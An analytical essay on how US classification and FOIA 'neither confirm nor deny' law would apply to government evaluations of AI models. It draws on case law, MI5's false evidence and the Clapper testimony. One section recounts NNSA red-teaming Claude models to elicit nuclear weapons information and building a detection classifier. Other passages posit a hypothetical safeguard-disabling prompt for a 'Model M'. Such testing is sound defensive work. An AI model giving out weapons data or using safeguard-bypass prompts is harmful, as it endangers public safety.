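The government's own complaints suggest that these rules don't work very well. Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Fifteen years later, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, was still treating overclassification as a priority. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the board complains that interviews by the commission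 on the September 11 attacks remain classified more than two decades later, against the commission's wishes.

The Pentagon has also acknowledged the problem. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice in August mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification. These complaints are about the whole system, and AI evaluations may be misclassified more or less often, but an official who classified too many AI results would not be unusual.

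### Nuclear results are secret from the start

Executive Order 13526 leaves nuclear weapons information to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which "Restricted Data" is secret from the moment it exists, before any official has looked at it. According to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.725.3 Definitions*, the term covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to generate energy.

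Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162* (Counsel Stack), data leaves this category only after officials determine that they can publish it without undue risk to the country's defence and security. This reverses the usual default, under which a result such as Model M's biology score stays unclassified unless someone classifies it. If Model M explains to government testers how to build a warhead, the transcript stays secret until officials review it and determine that it can be published.

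An AI model could in principle create Restricted Data by itself. Someone with no security clearance might ask a chatbot about warheads, and it might work out a correct design from published physics. A regulation in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) covers information that people in the United States generate privately, without a government contract. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether such information is Restricted Data, and can't delegate the decision. The regulation's drafters may never have considered whether a chatbot's answer counts as information generated "by persons".

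These rules make it hard for an AI company to find out what accurate information its model can give about nuclear weapons, since its staff ordinarily can't see the secret information they would need to check the answers. Anthropic described such testing as "challenging for a private company acting alone" in a statement carried by Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025).

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic test its models. In April 2024 it began trying to make Claude 3 Sonnet reveal dangerous nuclear information, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

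After a year of testing in a secure environment, Anthropic and NNSA began to develop protections together, as Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* recounts. NNSA listed signs that a conversation about nuclear matters might be dangerous, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. They tested it on more than 300 artificial prompts, and NNSA checked whether it had sorted them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. It was 96% accurate. By August 2025 Anthropic was running it on a limited amount of Claude's traffic, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports.

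The 96% figure measures how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much Claude told NNSA's testers or whether the newer model was more dangerous than the older one. Those results apparently remain unpublished, and any transcript with secret details of weapon design would automatically be Restricted Data. NNSA still used them, turning what it knew into a list of warning signs that a private company could build into a commercial product.

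### What classification does not reach

Suppose Model M's developer runs its own version of the hospital test, and the model succeeds in 33 of 50 attempts. That result belongs to the company. Unless the company ran the test for the government or drew on classified information, an official would struggle to meet the ownership condition, however dangerous the result seemed. If the agency shares its own classified result of 31 with the company, the company can still publish its own result but not the agency's.

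A company might, however, agree to give up that freedom. The nondisclosure requirements in Executive Order 14409 seem mainly intended to keep the government from leaking companies' secrets, but without seeing the review framework, outsiders can't tell whether companies also promise to keep results secret.

Classification also doesn't cover the result if a university laboratory buys access to Model M after its release and measures a success rate of 29 in 50. Publishing that result wouldn't declassify the government's figure of 31 in 50. But it would weaken the government's case for secrecy, because the official would have to describe the damage that disclosing 31 in 50 could cause when 29 in 50 was already public.

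Scale's chemistry test is a less clear-cut example of outside measurement. According to FedScoop, the test was meant to help government agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry. An official could have argued that the results met the ownership condition because Scale produced them "for" the government, but there is no sign that anyone did.

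## When can an agency refuse to say whether a result exists?

Even when an agency has properly classified a test score, it usually still has to tell a requester that it holds the record. It may refuse to confirm or deny that the record exists only if a FOIA exemption covers the fact of its existence or nonexistence. The D.C. Circuit stated both rules in *Knight First Amendment Institute v. CIA* (2021).

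In the hypothetical case of Model M, the agency may be able to classify the prompt that disables the safeguards, but nobody could disable them just by knowing that a report exists. To refuse to say whether the report exists, the agency needs a separate reason why confirming or denying it would cause harm.

### Where the power to refuse comes from

For Exemption 1, the power to refuse comes from section 3.6(a) of Executive Order 13526, President Obama's order on classification. An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has a record whenever the record's existence or nonexistence is itself classified. That fact has to meet the same conditions for classification as a score, so an official must be able to describe the damage that revealing it could do.

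To use Exemption 3, an agency needs a secrecy statute rather than classification. In a Supreme Court brief, the Department of Justice (2024) defended the CIA's refusal to say what else it had about who controlled Camp 7, a detention site at Guantánamo Bay. The department relied on the National Security Act of 1947, which protects intelligence sources and methods.

The NSA has a broader statute, section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, under which no law can force the agency to disclose its functions or any information about its activities. The NSA has to show only that the information concerns its activities, not that disclosure would do damage.

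In 2012 the D.C. Circuit applied this statute to a request for the NSA's communications with Google. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had made the request after Google reported a cyberattack from China. The NSA refused to confirm or deny having any such communications, and the court upheld the refusal, even for messages that Google might have sent without being asked.

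Agencies also give NCND replies on grounds unrelated to national security. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Urges D.C. Court to End FBI's Stonewalling over Payments* (2026) describes a request for records of FBI payments to social media companies. The FBI cited an exemption for law-enforcement techniques and refused to confirm or deny having any. The group argues that the FBI can't assume every such record was compiled for law enforcement, and in June it asked a court to order the FBI to produce them.

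### How much an agency has to prove

Nathan Gardels, a University of California student, asked the CIA about its dealings with the university. The CIA released documents about its open contacts but refused to say whether it had any secret ones. In *Gardels v. CIA* (1982), Judge Davis upheld the refusal because the CIA had explained how either answer would expose its sources.

If the CIA confirmed that it had secret contacts at the university, foreign intelligence services could look for them and stop their own citizens from studying there. A denial could also help those services, because the CIA had received more than 125 similar requests, covering about 100 colleges and universities. If it denied having contacts at each school where it had none, foreign services could concentrate on the rest. An agency therefore has to justify refusing to give either answer.

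The CIA won again in *Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2007). Paul Wolf, a historical researcher, had asked for its records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician assassinated in 1948. Judge Henderson accepted that confirming or denying that the records existed could reveal whom the CIA was interested in, and that living informants might stop trusting the agency if it exposed dead ones. The court sent part of the case back only because a CIA director had apparently discussed such records in Congress in 1948.

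*Wolf* also contains the standard that courts still use. FOIA puts the burden of proof on the agency and requires the judge to decide the matter afresh. In national security cases, however, the judge must give the agency's affidavit "substantial weight". If the affidavit explains the refusal in reasonably specific detail, and no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith seriously undermines it, the agency's reason only has to be "logical" or "plausible".

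That standard is easy to meet, especially because the requester can't see any records and the judge ordinarily sees only the affidavits. Henderson acknowledged that a prediction of harm is always speculative to some extent. A judge who thinks the harm unlikely may still have to accept it as plausible.

The agency must give its reasons in public as far as it can, but requesters still have to insist on it. The rule dates from Harriet Ann Phillippi's lawsuit over the Glomar Explorer. In August 2026, US Right to Know (2026), a group seeking records on the origins of COVID-19, asked a judge to order the CIA to file a public declaration supporting a "neither confirm nor deny" reply the agency had sent that month.

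Agencies sometimes justify only part of a refusal. In *Government Accountability Project v. CIA*, which the Department of Justice summarised in 2021, the judge wouldn't rule for the CIA on unsolicited messages it had received, because receiving a message doesn't show that the CIA was interested in the subject. But the judge didn't rule for the requester either, because neither side had developed the argument. An AI company that sends the CIA its own test results unsolicited might create records of this kind.

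A lawsuit can also end a refusal without a ruling. *The NSA, Tucker Carlson, and Me* (2026), an essay by a former congressional staffer, recounts how the NSA refused to confirm or deny having emails about him. After he sued, the agency released them. If revealing that the emails existed had really been too dangerous, it's hard to see why a lawsuit would have made it safe.

### Whether the agency must search first

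The most important recent decision came from the D.C. Circuit in July 2025. The non-profit Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability had asked six agencies for records about the surveillance of 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. It wanted to know whether the agencies had collected the members' communications from the internet's main cables, or had revealed the members' names in intelligence reports that would normally hide them. All six refused to confirm or deny that they had such records, without searching their files.

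In *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability v. United States Department of Justice* (2025), the group argued that an agency can't know whether it has something to release until it looks. It relied on two FOIA requirements: agencies must make "reasonable efforts" to search, and they must release the harmless parts of a record when they can. Judge Millett rejected both arguments. An earlier decision had settled that no search was necessary, and she agreed with it. An agency couldn't report the outcome of a search without revealing what its refusal to confirm or deny was meant to protect.

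An agency can lawfully refuse to say whether it has tested Model M even if it doesn't know. This is odd, but it follows from the theory that either answer would be harmful. A practical drawback is that nobody at the agency has to look at any report and consider whether its existence is still worth hiding.

The group also complained that the agencies had set no date for declassification and marked nothing as classified. Millett answered that a fact in an official's mind can't be marked because it isn't written down, and that an official can validly classify information before setting a date. Notice & Comment's *FOIA and Classification Procedures*, a commentary on the ruling, calls this sensible but raises a concern about its effect on old secrets. Dates and stated reasons help a court decide years later whether something should still be classified.

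The lack of a declassification date matters more for AI than for most secrets, because the existence of an unreleased model may stop being sensitive on the day the model goes on sale. A requester would probably have to ask again after the release.

In its application for more time (2025), the Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability said it planned to ask the Supreme Court whether FOIA allows NCND replies at all, and whether agencies must search before giving one. The Court declined to hear the case on 23 February 2026 (*Order List*, 2026). That leaves the 2025 decision in force, but it doesn't mean the justices agreed with it.

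### Refusing only part of a request

An agency can answer part of a request and refuse to confirm or deny the rest. In the Guantánamo case, the CIA released two documents with redactions and identified a third, then refused to confirm or deny whether any others existed. In a letter quoted in *Pickering v. CIA* (2026), the CIA limited its refusal to records that would reveal "a classified association" between the agency and the requester's client.

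Courts sometimes impose such a split. In an earlier case brought by the same privacy group, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2022) let the FBI refuse the request for one category of records but ordered it to search for the other. In another of the group's cases, about the agencies' use of commercially available data on members of Congress, a *Memorandum Opinion* granted four agencies only part of what they requested.

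The wording of a request can decide the outcome. In the 2025 case, the group argued that its request also covered harmless policy documents, such as a general guide to revealing the names of members of Congress. Millett replied that the group had asked only about 48 named people, and that the agencies had to read the request as written.

Someone interested in Model M should therefore ask separately for the agency's policy on choosing which models to test. The agency might refuse to confirm a report on Model M, but it would struggle to explain why the existence of a general policy was secret.

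### Four requests about AI models

No NCND reply about a particular AI evaluation had become public by December 2026. Agencies don't have to publish their replies, so a requester may have received one and kept it private. No court is known to have ruled on such a reply. The predictions below are inferences, mostly from cases about spying.

| Request | What a yes or no might reveal | Would an NCND reply probably survive in court? |
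|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests of a named American model already on sale | That CAISI did or didn't test a public product | No, except perhaps for tests in classified settings |
| The NSA's tests of an unreleased American model | That the model exists and interests the NSA | Yes |
| A record designating a model as a covered frontier model | On which side of a classified threshold the model falls | Yes, if the NSA receives the request |
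| Tests of a Chinese model | Little if the model is public, but perhaps a source if it isn't | Only if the model is not public |

CAISI would have the weakest case for refusing to say whether a result exists. It belongs to the Commerce Department, has announced testing agreements with companies, and was still officially responsible for unclassified evaluations in November 2026. An official would have to explain how it harms national security for the public to learn that CAISI tested a model anyone can buy. CAISI could still withhold the contents of a report, and might have a good reason to refuse to discuss tests in the classified environments that its newer agreements allow. It could refuse only in part, as the CIA did in the Guantánamo case.

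A company's wish for privacy would give CAISI little basis for refusing to say whether a result exists. Agencies can sometimes refuse to confirm that a law-enforcement record about a named person exists, because confirming it would invade that person's privacy. As Millett noted, that protection doesn't extend to corporations.

The NSA would be in a much stronger position. Its tests are among its activities, so section 6 of its statute seems to cover them whether or not the result is classified. The Google case is a close precedent, since it also concerned what the NSA might know about the security of an American company's products. The NSA could argue that foreign spies could use a confirmation to choose which laboratory to target, or a denial to identify a model the agency had not examined.

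Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA's director a public role in deciding which models count as covered, so the NSA could hardly refuse to confirm that it assesses AI models. But it could still refuse to say which ones. The State Department made a related argument in the 2025 case. The government had acknowledged only that the NSA collects communications from the internet's main cables, so an answer from another agency could reveal whether that agency did too. The CIA might make the same argument if someone requested its tests of Model M.

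A request for a document designating Model M as a covered frontier model is unusual because confirming that the document exists would reveal its contents. If the agency has one, Model M passed the government's classified threshold for hacking ability. Confirming the existence of "any assessment of Model M" would reveal less, since an assessment might exist whatever its result.

Several such answers together could expose the threshold. Suppose four models score 20, 35, 50 and 65 on a public hacking test. If the government confirms that it designated only the last two, the threshold probably lies between the abilities of the models that scored 35 and 50. The public test may not match the classified one exactly, but a foreign developer would still learn something useful. A court would probably find this reason for refusing to answer plausible.

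One reasonable counterargument is that the secret may not be well kept, since the developer knows the designation and partners with early access might guess it. However, courts don't treat widespread private knowledge as an official admission. The outcome would be less certain if the request went to the Treasury or the Department of Homeland Security, which also helped set up the process, because neither would be answering mainly about its own intelligence work.

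Whether an agency can refuse to say if it has results for a Chinese model depends mostly on how the government obtained the model. Confirming that results exist for an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 reveals no secret source. But if the CIA had tested a model that a Chinese laboratory had never released, confirming the test would suggest that someone had stolen or leaked the weights, and the laboratory might then find the source. The CIA described much the same harm in *Gardels*.

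### Why the reply must be uniform

In the 2025 case, the NSA gave an example with three people. If the agency said it had no intelligence on Persons A and B but refused to answer about Person C, anyone comparing the replies would conclude that it had intelligence on C. They would also learn that A and B can communicate without the NSA listening.

The same thing could happen if a rival company heard rumours of an unreleased model called Heron, Osprey or Kestrel, and asked the NSA about all three. If Kestrel were the real model, the NSA would have to refuse to discuss Heron and Osprey as well to protect it, even though those two may never have existed.

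A little probability shows how much an inconsistent policy gives away. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone asks, that a record exists. The agency always refuses when there is a record, and refuses with probability *q* when there isn't. After a refusal, the probability that a record exists is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose people request records about 1,000 models, and the agency has records on 300 of them, so *p* is 0.3. If it refuses every request, *q* is 1, and 300 of its 1,000 refusals are for models it has records on. A requester who is refused should still think there is a 30% chance that a record exists.

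Now suppose the agency refuses only a fifth of the requests for which it has no record, and tells the other requesters that it has none. It refuses 300 times when it has a record and 140 times when it doesn't, so the probability that a refusal conceals a record rises to about 68% (300 of 440). If it refused only when it had a record, every refusal would reveal that one exists.

A uniform refusal only avoids giving outsiders new information. If they are already 95% sure that the government has tested a famous new model, they should still be 95% sure afterward. An NCND reply is therefore more useful for a model that few people have heard of than for one whose developer has publicly agreed to government tests.

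Agencies also find it difficult to refuse consistently when officials want to reassure the public. *The NSA, Tucker Carlson, and Me* recounts how its author asked the NSA in 2019 whether it had records mentioning him. The NSA refused to say, arguing that a terrorist could use the same procedure to find out whether he was under surveillance. In June 2021, the television host Tucker Carlson claimed that the NSA was monitoring him. Within 24 hours, the agency announced that it had never targeted Carlson.

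The essay treats this as proof of a double standard. Whether Carlson was a target is a slightly different question from whether the NSA had records about him. The agency could have collected his messages while targeting someone else, so it hadn't said whether it had any records. But the denial still damaged the policy, because if the agency says one famous person isn't a target and refuses to say so about the next, people will reasonably suspect that the next person is one.

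An AI agency would face the same temptation. Suppose the public panics about Model N and officials announce that they never had reason to test it. The announcement would calm people, but the next time officials refused to say whether they had tested another model, the refusal would look more like an admission that they had.

### When silence looks like bad news

People may also draw conclusions when an agency doesn't publish a result, and economists have an argument for why they should. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it separately in 1981, mainly to explain why sellers might reveal the quality of their goods when no law requires it.

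Suppose an agency has tested five models and given them safety grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. It wants the public to think as well as possible of each model. It can publish any grade at no cost but can't lie, and everyone knows that it has tested all five.

If the agency publishes nothing about five models graded 1 to 5, the public will assume that each deserves the average grade, 3. The agency can improve the public's view of the two best models by publishing their grades, 5 and 4. The public then knows that the other three have grades of 1, 2 and 3, and assumes an average of 2. So the agency publishes the 3, and the assumed average for the last two falls to 1.5. It then publishes the 2, and the public correctly takes silence about the remaining model to mean a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

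Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if the public doesn't know which models the agency has tested. Suppose the agency has tested five of ten models, with one at each grade from 1 to 5, and the other five are equally safe on average. If it publishes the 3, 4 and 5, seven models have no published grade: the five untested ones, which average 3, and the two graded 1 and 2. The public would assume a grade of about 2.6 for each of the seven, which is their average. The agency then has no reason to publish the 2, because doing so would lower the public's estimate of that model.

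A uniform policy of neither confirming nor denying that results exist deliberately leaves outsiders unsure which models have been tested. It keeps them from distinguishing the worst models from untested ones, though it also protects good models whose developers want privacy.

The argument also fails if publishing even a good result has drawbacks for the agency. CAISI might withhold a good result to protect a classified test, or because the developer would stop cooperating if the agency published anything. The argument fails, too, if the public can't tell what the agency wants. Officials who want a larger budget might prefer to publish alarming results, in which case an unpublished result could be a good one.

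Even when the conditions hold, people may not reason this way. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people weren't suspicious enough of those who withheld information. Participants often guessed that the hidden number was better than it was, which benefited the people hiding it.

The American government's silence about individual models is therefore only weak evidence that they are dangerous. CAISI has published no report devoted to an American model since 2024, though some of its results were presumably reassuring. If it withholds good and bad results alike, readers can infer little from its silence about any one model.

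In Britain, withholding a result could soon reveal more than it does now. If AISI runs its Zero Energy test on other companies' models and publishes results for every major developer except one, readers will have some reason to suspect that the missing result was bad. They will have much less reason if they don't know whether that developer let AISI run the test.

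## What happens when officials have already spoken?

An agency generally can't refuse to confirm something it has already announced. American courts call an announcement with this effect an official acknowledgment. They apply the rule narrowly, so most of what American officials have said about AI tests wouldn't stop them from refusing a request about a particular model.

### The three requirements

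The D.C. Circuit set out the requirements in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990). Alan Fitzgibbon, a historian, wanted records about Jesús de Galíndez, a critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo who disappeared in New York in 1956. To overcome an otherwise valid exemption, a requester has to show that:

- the information requested is as specific as the information already released
- the two match
- an official and documented disclosure has made the information public

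The first two requirements overlap, and together they stop a requester from using a general statement to obtain the details. Testimony to Congress had established that the CIA had a particular station in the 1960s. Fitzgibbon wanted records about the station in the 1950s, and he lost on that point because the dates didn't match, as Henderson later explained in *Wolf*.

The third requirement excludes leaks and guesses, even widely believed ones. Courts accept that official confirmation can do harm even after the information has become public. William Colby made the same argument about the Glomar Explorer in 1975.

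### Admitting that a record exists

Once an official statement has established whether records exist, the agency can no longer refuse to confirm or deny that they exist, even if the statement revealed nothing about their contents.

In *Wolf*, the case about the CIA's records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, the D.C. Circuit applied the three requirements to an NCND reply for the first time. After Gaitán's assassination, riots broke out in Bogotá, and Congress investigated why the CIA had apparently failed to predict them. The agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, testified that it had predicted trouble, and he read aloud from its dispatches. One, from January 1948, described a university professor as close to Gaitán and an adviser to him.

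The trial judge thought Hillenkoetter had only read out a prepared statement. Henderson disagreed because Hillenkoetter had quoted from agency dispatches. She ruled that the CIA had to admit those dispatches existed, but that it could still refuse to say whether it had anything else on Gaitán. The CIA could also argue in the trial court that the dispatches' contents were exempt from disclosure.

Suppose the director of an agency tells Congress, "We tested Model M in March." If someone then requests all the agency's records on Model M, the agency must confirm that it has records of the March test. It may still refuse to say whether it tested the model again in April, and it may withhold the model's score, 31 successes in 50 attempts. If the director had also mentioned the score, the agency would probably have to release it, but not the prompt that disables the model's safeguards.

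In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the official's public statement matched the request less exactly. The American Civil Liberties Union had requested records about the use of drones to kill people, and the CIA refused to confirm or deny that it had any. Its director, Leon Panetta, had called drone strikes "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda's leaders. The trial judge ruled for the CIA. In a summary of what appears to be that ruling, the Department of Justice reports that the court didn't think a director had specifically acknowledged the CIA's involvement by acknowledging the programme.

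The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision. By then President Obama and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had also spoken publicly about drone strikes. None of them had said that the CIA operated the drones or held records about them. But Judge Merrick Garland found it unbelievable that an intelligence agency had no interest in the strikes, even if someone else carried them out, and he refused to endorse what he called "a fiction of deniability".

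The ACLU gained little from its victory. The CIA acknowledged that it had records but withheld their contents, and the courts upheld the withholding in 2015 and 2016. Garland had also left open the possibility that an agency could admit to having records without listing them or saying how many it had, though he thought that would take a particularly persuasive affidavit.

Another case shows how closely judges compare a statement with a request. In 2020 the acting director of national intelligence, Richard Grenell, declassified a memorandum listing officials for whom staff had requested the name of an American left unnamed in intelligence reports. The American was Michael Flynn, President Trump's first national security adviser, and the officials included Samantha Power, Obama's ambassador to the United Nations. A conservative legal group was already suing the NSA and the State Department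 for records of such requests, and it argued that both agencies had lost the right to refuse.

Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the argument in *Am. Ctr. for Law & Justice v. U.S. Nat'l Sec. Agency* (2020). The group had asked the State Department about requests from Power, and the government objected that the memorandum mentioned only requests made "for" her. McFadden rejected the distinction because a request that an assistant makes for an ambassador is the ambassador's request. The department therefore had to acknowledge records of those requests, which covered only six dates. The group had also asked the NSA about five other officials, but the NSA could keep refusing to confirm or deny that it had records because the memorandum mentioned none of the five.

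### Who can speak for an agency

An agency usually isn't bound by what another agency has disclosed. Otherwise, a clerk in one office could expose another agency's spies. In *Frugone v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1999), a man sought records from the CIA after the government's personnel office had acknowledged his relationship with the CIA. The D.C. Circuit held that this acknowledgment wasn't an official disclosure by the CIA.

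*Knight First Amendment Institute v. CIA* (2021) applied the same rule to a more public statement. After the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018, the institute wanted to know whether American intelligence agencies had learned of a threat to him and warned him. A State Department spokesman had told reporters that the United States had no advance knowledge of his disappearance. The court held that the State Department couldn't acknowledge anything on behalf of the intelligence agencies, so those agencies could still refuse to say whether they had records.

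A visible trace of one agency's information in another's report may not force the first agency to say whether it has records. In *Moore v. CIA* (2011), the FBI had released a report after removing some material at the CIA's request, and a CIA officer had confirmed this under oath. The D.C. Circuit still let the CIA refuse to confirm or deny having records on the subject. If CAISI published a report on Model M with one paragraph blacked out at the NSA's request, the NSA could probably still refuse to say what else it had on the model.

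The main exception is for statements by an agency's superiors. In *ACLU v. CIA*, the president and his adviser could speak for the CIA because the president headed the executive branch, which included the CIA. McFadden treated Grenell's memorandum the same way because the State Department's intelligence bureau reported to the director of national intelligence.

Former officials, members of Congress and journalists can't acknowledge information on an agency's behalf. The CIA won the Guantánamo case even though the lawyer who brought it relied on a Senate committee's report that, according to the D.C. Circuit (2024), referred to the CIA's "operational control" over 14 detainees at the base.

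The president can make an official acknowledgment, but a vague remark isn't enough. In July 2017 Trump tweeted that the *Washington Post* had invented facts about his ending "massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels". The *New York Times* and Jason Leopold, a BuzzFeed reporter, each used the post to challenge a CIA refusal. Both lost, in *New York Times v. CIA* (2020) and *Leopold v. CIA* (2021). Trump hadn't mentioned the CIA, and it wasn't clear which of the newspaper's facts he was disputing. The court in the *Times* case also refused to treat the post as having declassified anything.

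These rulings are hard to reconcile fully with *ACLU v. CIA*, in which no official had mentioned the CIA's records either. But officials in that case had made more statements about drones, and those statements left little doubt about their meaning. A requester who relies on an inference from official statements seems to need an inference that nobody could reasonably avoid.

### What officials have said about AI tests

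NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, which CAISI announced in May 2026 and then removed, is an official and documented statement. If somebody requested the reports of all evaluations completed by 5 May, CAISI could hardly refuse to say whether any existed.

The count of more than 40 evaluations would be much less useful to a requester who wanted the report on one unreleased model, because CAISI didn't list the models. It named three developers, but only as companies that had signed agreements allowing tests. It might have signed with xAI before testing any of xAI's models. It also said that evaluators "from across government" may take part, which doesn't establish that the NSA tested any model.

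CAISI's removal of the announcement probably makes no legal difference. Under *Fitzgibbon*, the information must already have been made public, but it doesn't have to stay available. Hillenkoetter's testimony was more than 50 years old when Wolf made his request. A requester would need to prove what the removed page contained, but a stored copy survives.

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 gave ExploitBench scores for three named American models, so CAISI can't now refuse to confirm that it ran that test on them. Its Kimi K3 assessment gave an average for unnamed American models, which doesn't confirm that CAISI tested any particular one.

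Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. CAISI belongs to his department, so he can presumably make an acknowledgment on its behalf. CAISI's lawyers could cite *Leopold* and argue that "the government" might have meant another agency. A requester could reply, as in *ACLU v. CIA*, that it's implausible for the department's own AI testing centre to have no records on a model that Lutnick said the government had analysed. The requester would have the better argument, but winning would only establish that CAISI had some records on Fable 5, perhaps just emails about the approval.

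A company's own report doesn't count as official acknowledgment. If Model M's developer announced that CAISI had attacked the model 50 times, CAISI would not have acknowledged anything. In the 2012 case about communications between Google and the NSA, press reports that the two were working together made no difference. But a detailed report from the developer would make it harder for CAISI to explain what harm its own confirmation would cause.

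| Statement | What it officially establishes | Whom it would probably bind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's count of evaluations in May | That CAISI had completed more than 40, some on unreleased models | CAISI |
| CAISI's ExploitBench scores in July | That CAISI ran this test on three named American models, and their scores | CAISI |
| Lutnick's statement about Fable 5 | That the government analysed the model | CAISI, if a court accepts the inference |
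| A developer's report that CAISI tested its model | Nothing | No agency |
| AISI's published results for an American model | Nothing about American tests | No American agency |

None of these statements would force the NSA to answer, but it would probably have to if the president or the director of national intelligence announced that the NSA had tested Model M.

The law gives officials a reason to speak in general terms. An agency that announces 40 tests without naming the models can take credit for them and still refuse to confirm or deny almost any particular test. It loses that option for each model it names. CAISI preserved the option by leaving out the names, but there is no evidence that it did so for this reason, and it may have wanted to protect companies' plans.

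### What MI5 told the courts

An earlier statement can also cause trouble outside FOIA. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, got into much worse trouble by falsely telling courts that it had kept silent.

In June 2020, MI5's head of communications phoned Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist, and told him that a man he was investigating was an MI5 agent. The officer wanted De Simone to leave the man out of a broadcast. They spoke nine times, once for 45 minutes. The officer also departed from NCND about five other people De Simone was investigating.

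In 2022 the BBC planned to name the man, known in court as X, as a dangerous extremist who had abused two partners. The attorney general asked the High Court to prevent it. An MI5 deputy director said in a witness statement that during the 2020 conversations the service had "neither confirmed nor denied" whether X was an agent.

Special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers representing someone shut out of a secret hearing, asked to see notes of the conversations. MI5 answered that there were none, and that somebody would have recorded any departure from NCND. It also said that it had no policy of making notes of all calls with journalists, but its written policy required officers to record every contact with the media. In *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (2025), the High Court observed that the missing notes should have made MI5 less confident of its account.

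The false evidence helped persuade a judge to hold part of the case in secret. It also affected a case that one of X's former partners, known as Beth, brought against MI5 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services. In June 2024 the tribunal let MI5 refuse to confirm or deny that X was an agent, and remarked that it had gone to "extensive lengths" to uphold the policy.

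The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees MI5, had doubts before either court did. In August 2022 its inspectors found a document suggesting that an officer had permission to tell the BBC about X. The commissioner concluded that MI5 had departed from its policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND). MI5 denied this, and the commissioner accepted its denial in March 2024.

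But De Simone had kept notes and recordings. MI5's lawyers listened to the recordings at the BBC in December 2024, and in January 2025 MI5 admitted that its evidence was false. It still refused to confirm or deny that X was an agent until 23 May. The High Court called that position "patently unrealistic", and pointed out that it cast formal doubt on De Simone's truthfulness even though the government didn't seriously dispute his recordings.

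In July 2025 the three judges concluded that MI5 had misled the High Court, the tribunal, the special advocates and the commissioner, but they made no finding about whether anyone had lied. MI5 had offered two investigations that blamed mistakes and poor memory, but the investigators in both had reached their conclusions without asking De Simone for his records. The judges refused to rely on either investigation and called for another.

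Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner, led the investigation. He found that nobody had properly authorised the disclosure, that the officer who made it knew throughout what he had done, and that other people at MI5 knew too, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts* quotes him as writing of "false evidence, based on lies". MI5 accepted his findings "without reservation" in court, according to JNS's *Britain’s MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence*.

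MI5 caused much of this trouble by making an absolute claim about its own past. If it had told the judge in a secret hearing that an officer had confidentially confirmed X's role to one journalist, it might still have won the injunction. The BBC didn't ask the court in 2025 to lift the ban on identifying X.

An American court probably wouldn't have treated the telephone calls as an official acknowledgment, because the officer made them privately and MI5 kept no public record of them. The false witness statement would still have mattered, because a court can refuse to defer to an agency's affidavit when there are signs of bad faith, as the D.C. Circuit reaffirmed in 2025.

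An AI agency could make the same mistake. Suppose its press officer quietly tells a reporter that Model M passed its tests, to stop an alarming story. A year later, the agency swears in a FOIA case that it has never confirmed or denied testing any model. The official who signs the affidavit may believe it is true, as MI5's deputy director said he had believed his own statement.

### James Clapper's answer to the Senate

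James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, got into trouble by denying something when he could have declined to answer. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans, a question Wyden had sent him the day before. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then added, "Not wittingly."

In June, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, which showed the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Clapper told an interviewer that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He then apologised to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had been thinking of the contents of communications. These explanations don't fit together well, because the first suggests he was protecting a secret and the second that he had misunderstood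 the question.

Clapper could have offered to answer in a closed session. Some listeners would have taken that as a yes, but he would not have had a false statement to correct.

### What the contradictions cost

MI5 and Clapper faced relatively minor legal consequences. MI5 had to give up NCND for X, and in March 2026 it settled Beth's claim for a sum her lawyers call substantial in the Centre for Women's Justice's *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings' by MI5*. Her claim was mainly about how MI5 had handled X, so the settlement doesn't show what the false evidence alone cost MI5. Prosecutors never charged Clapper, and he stayed in office until January 2017.

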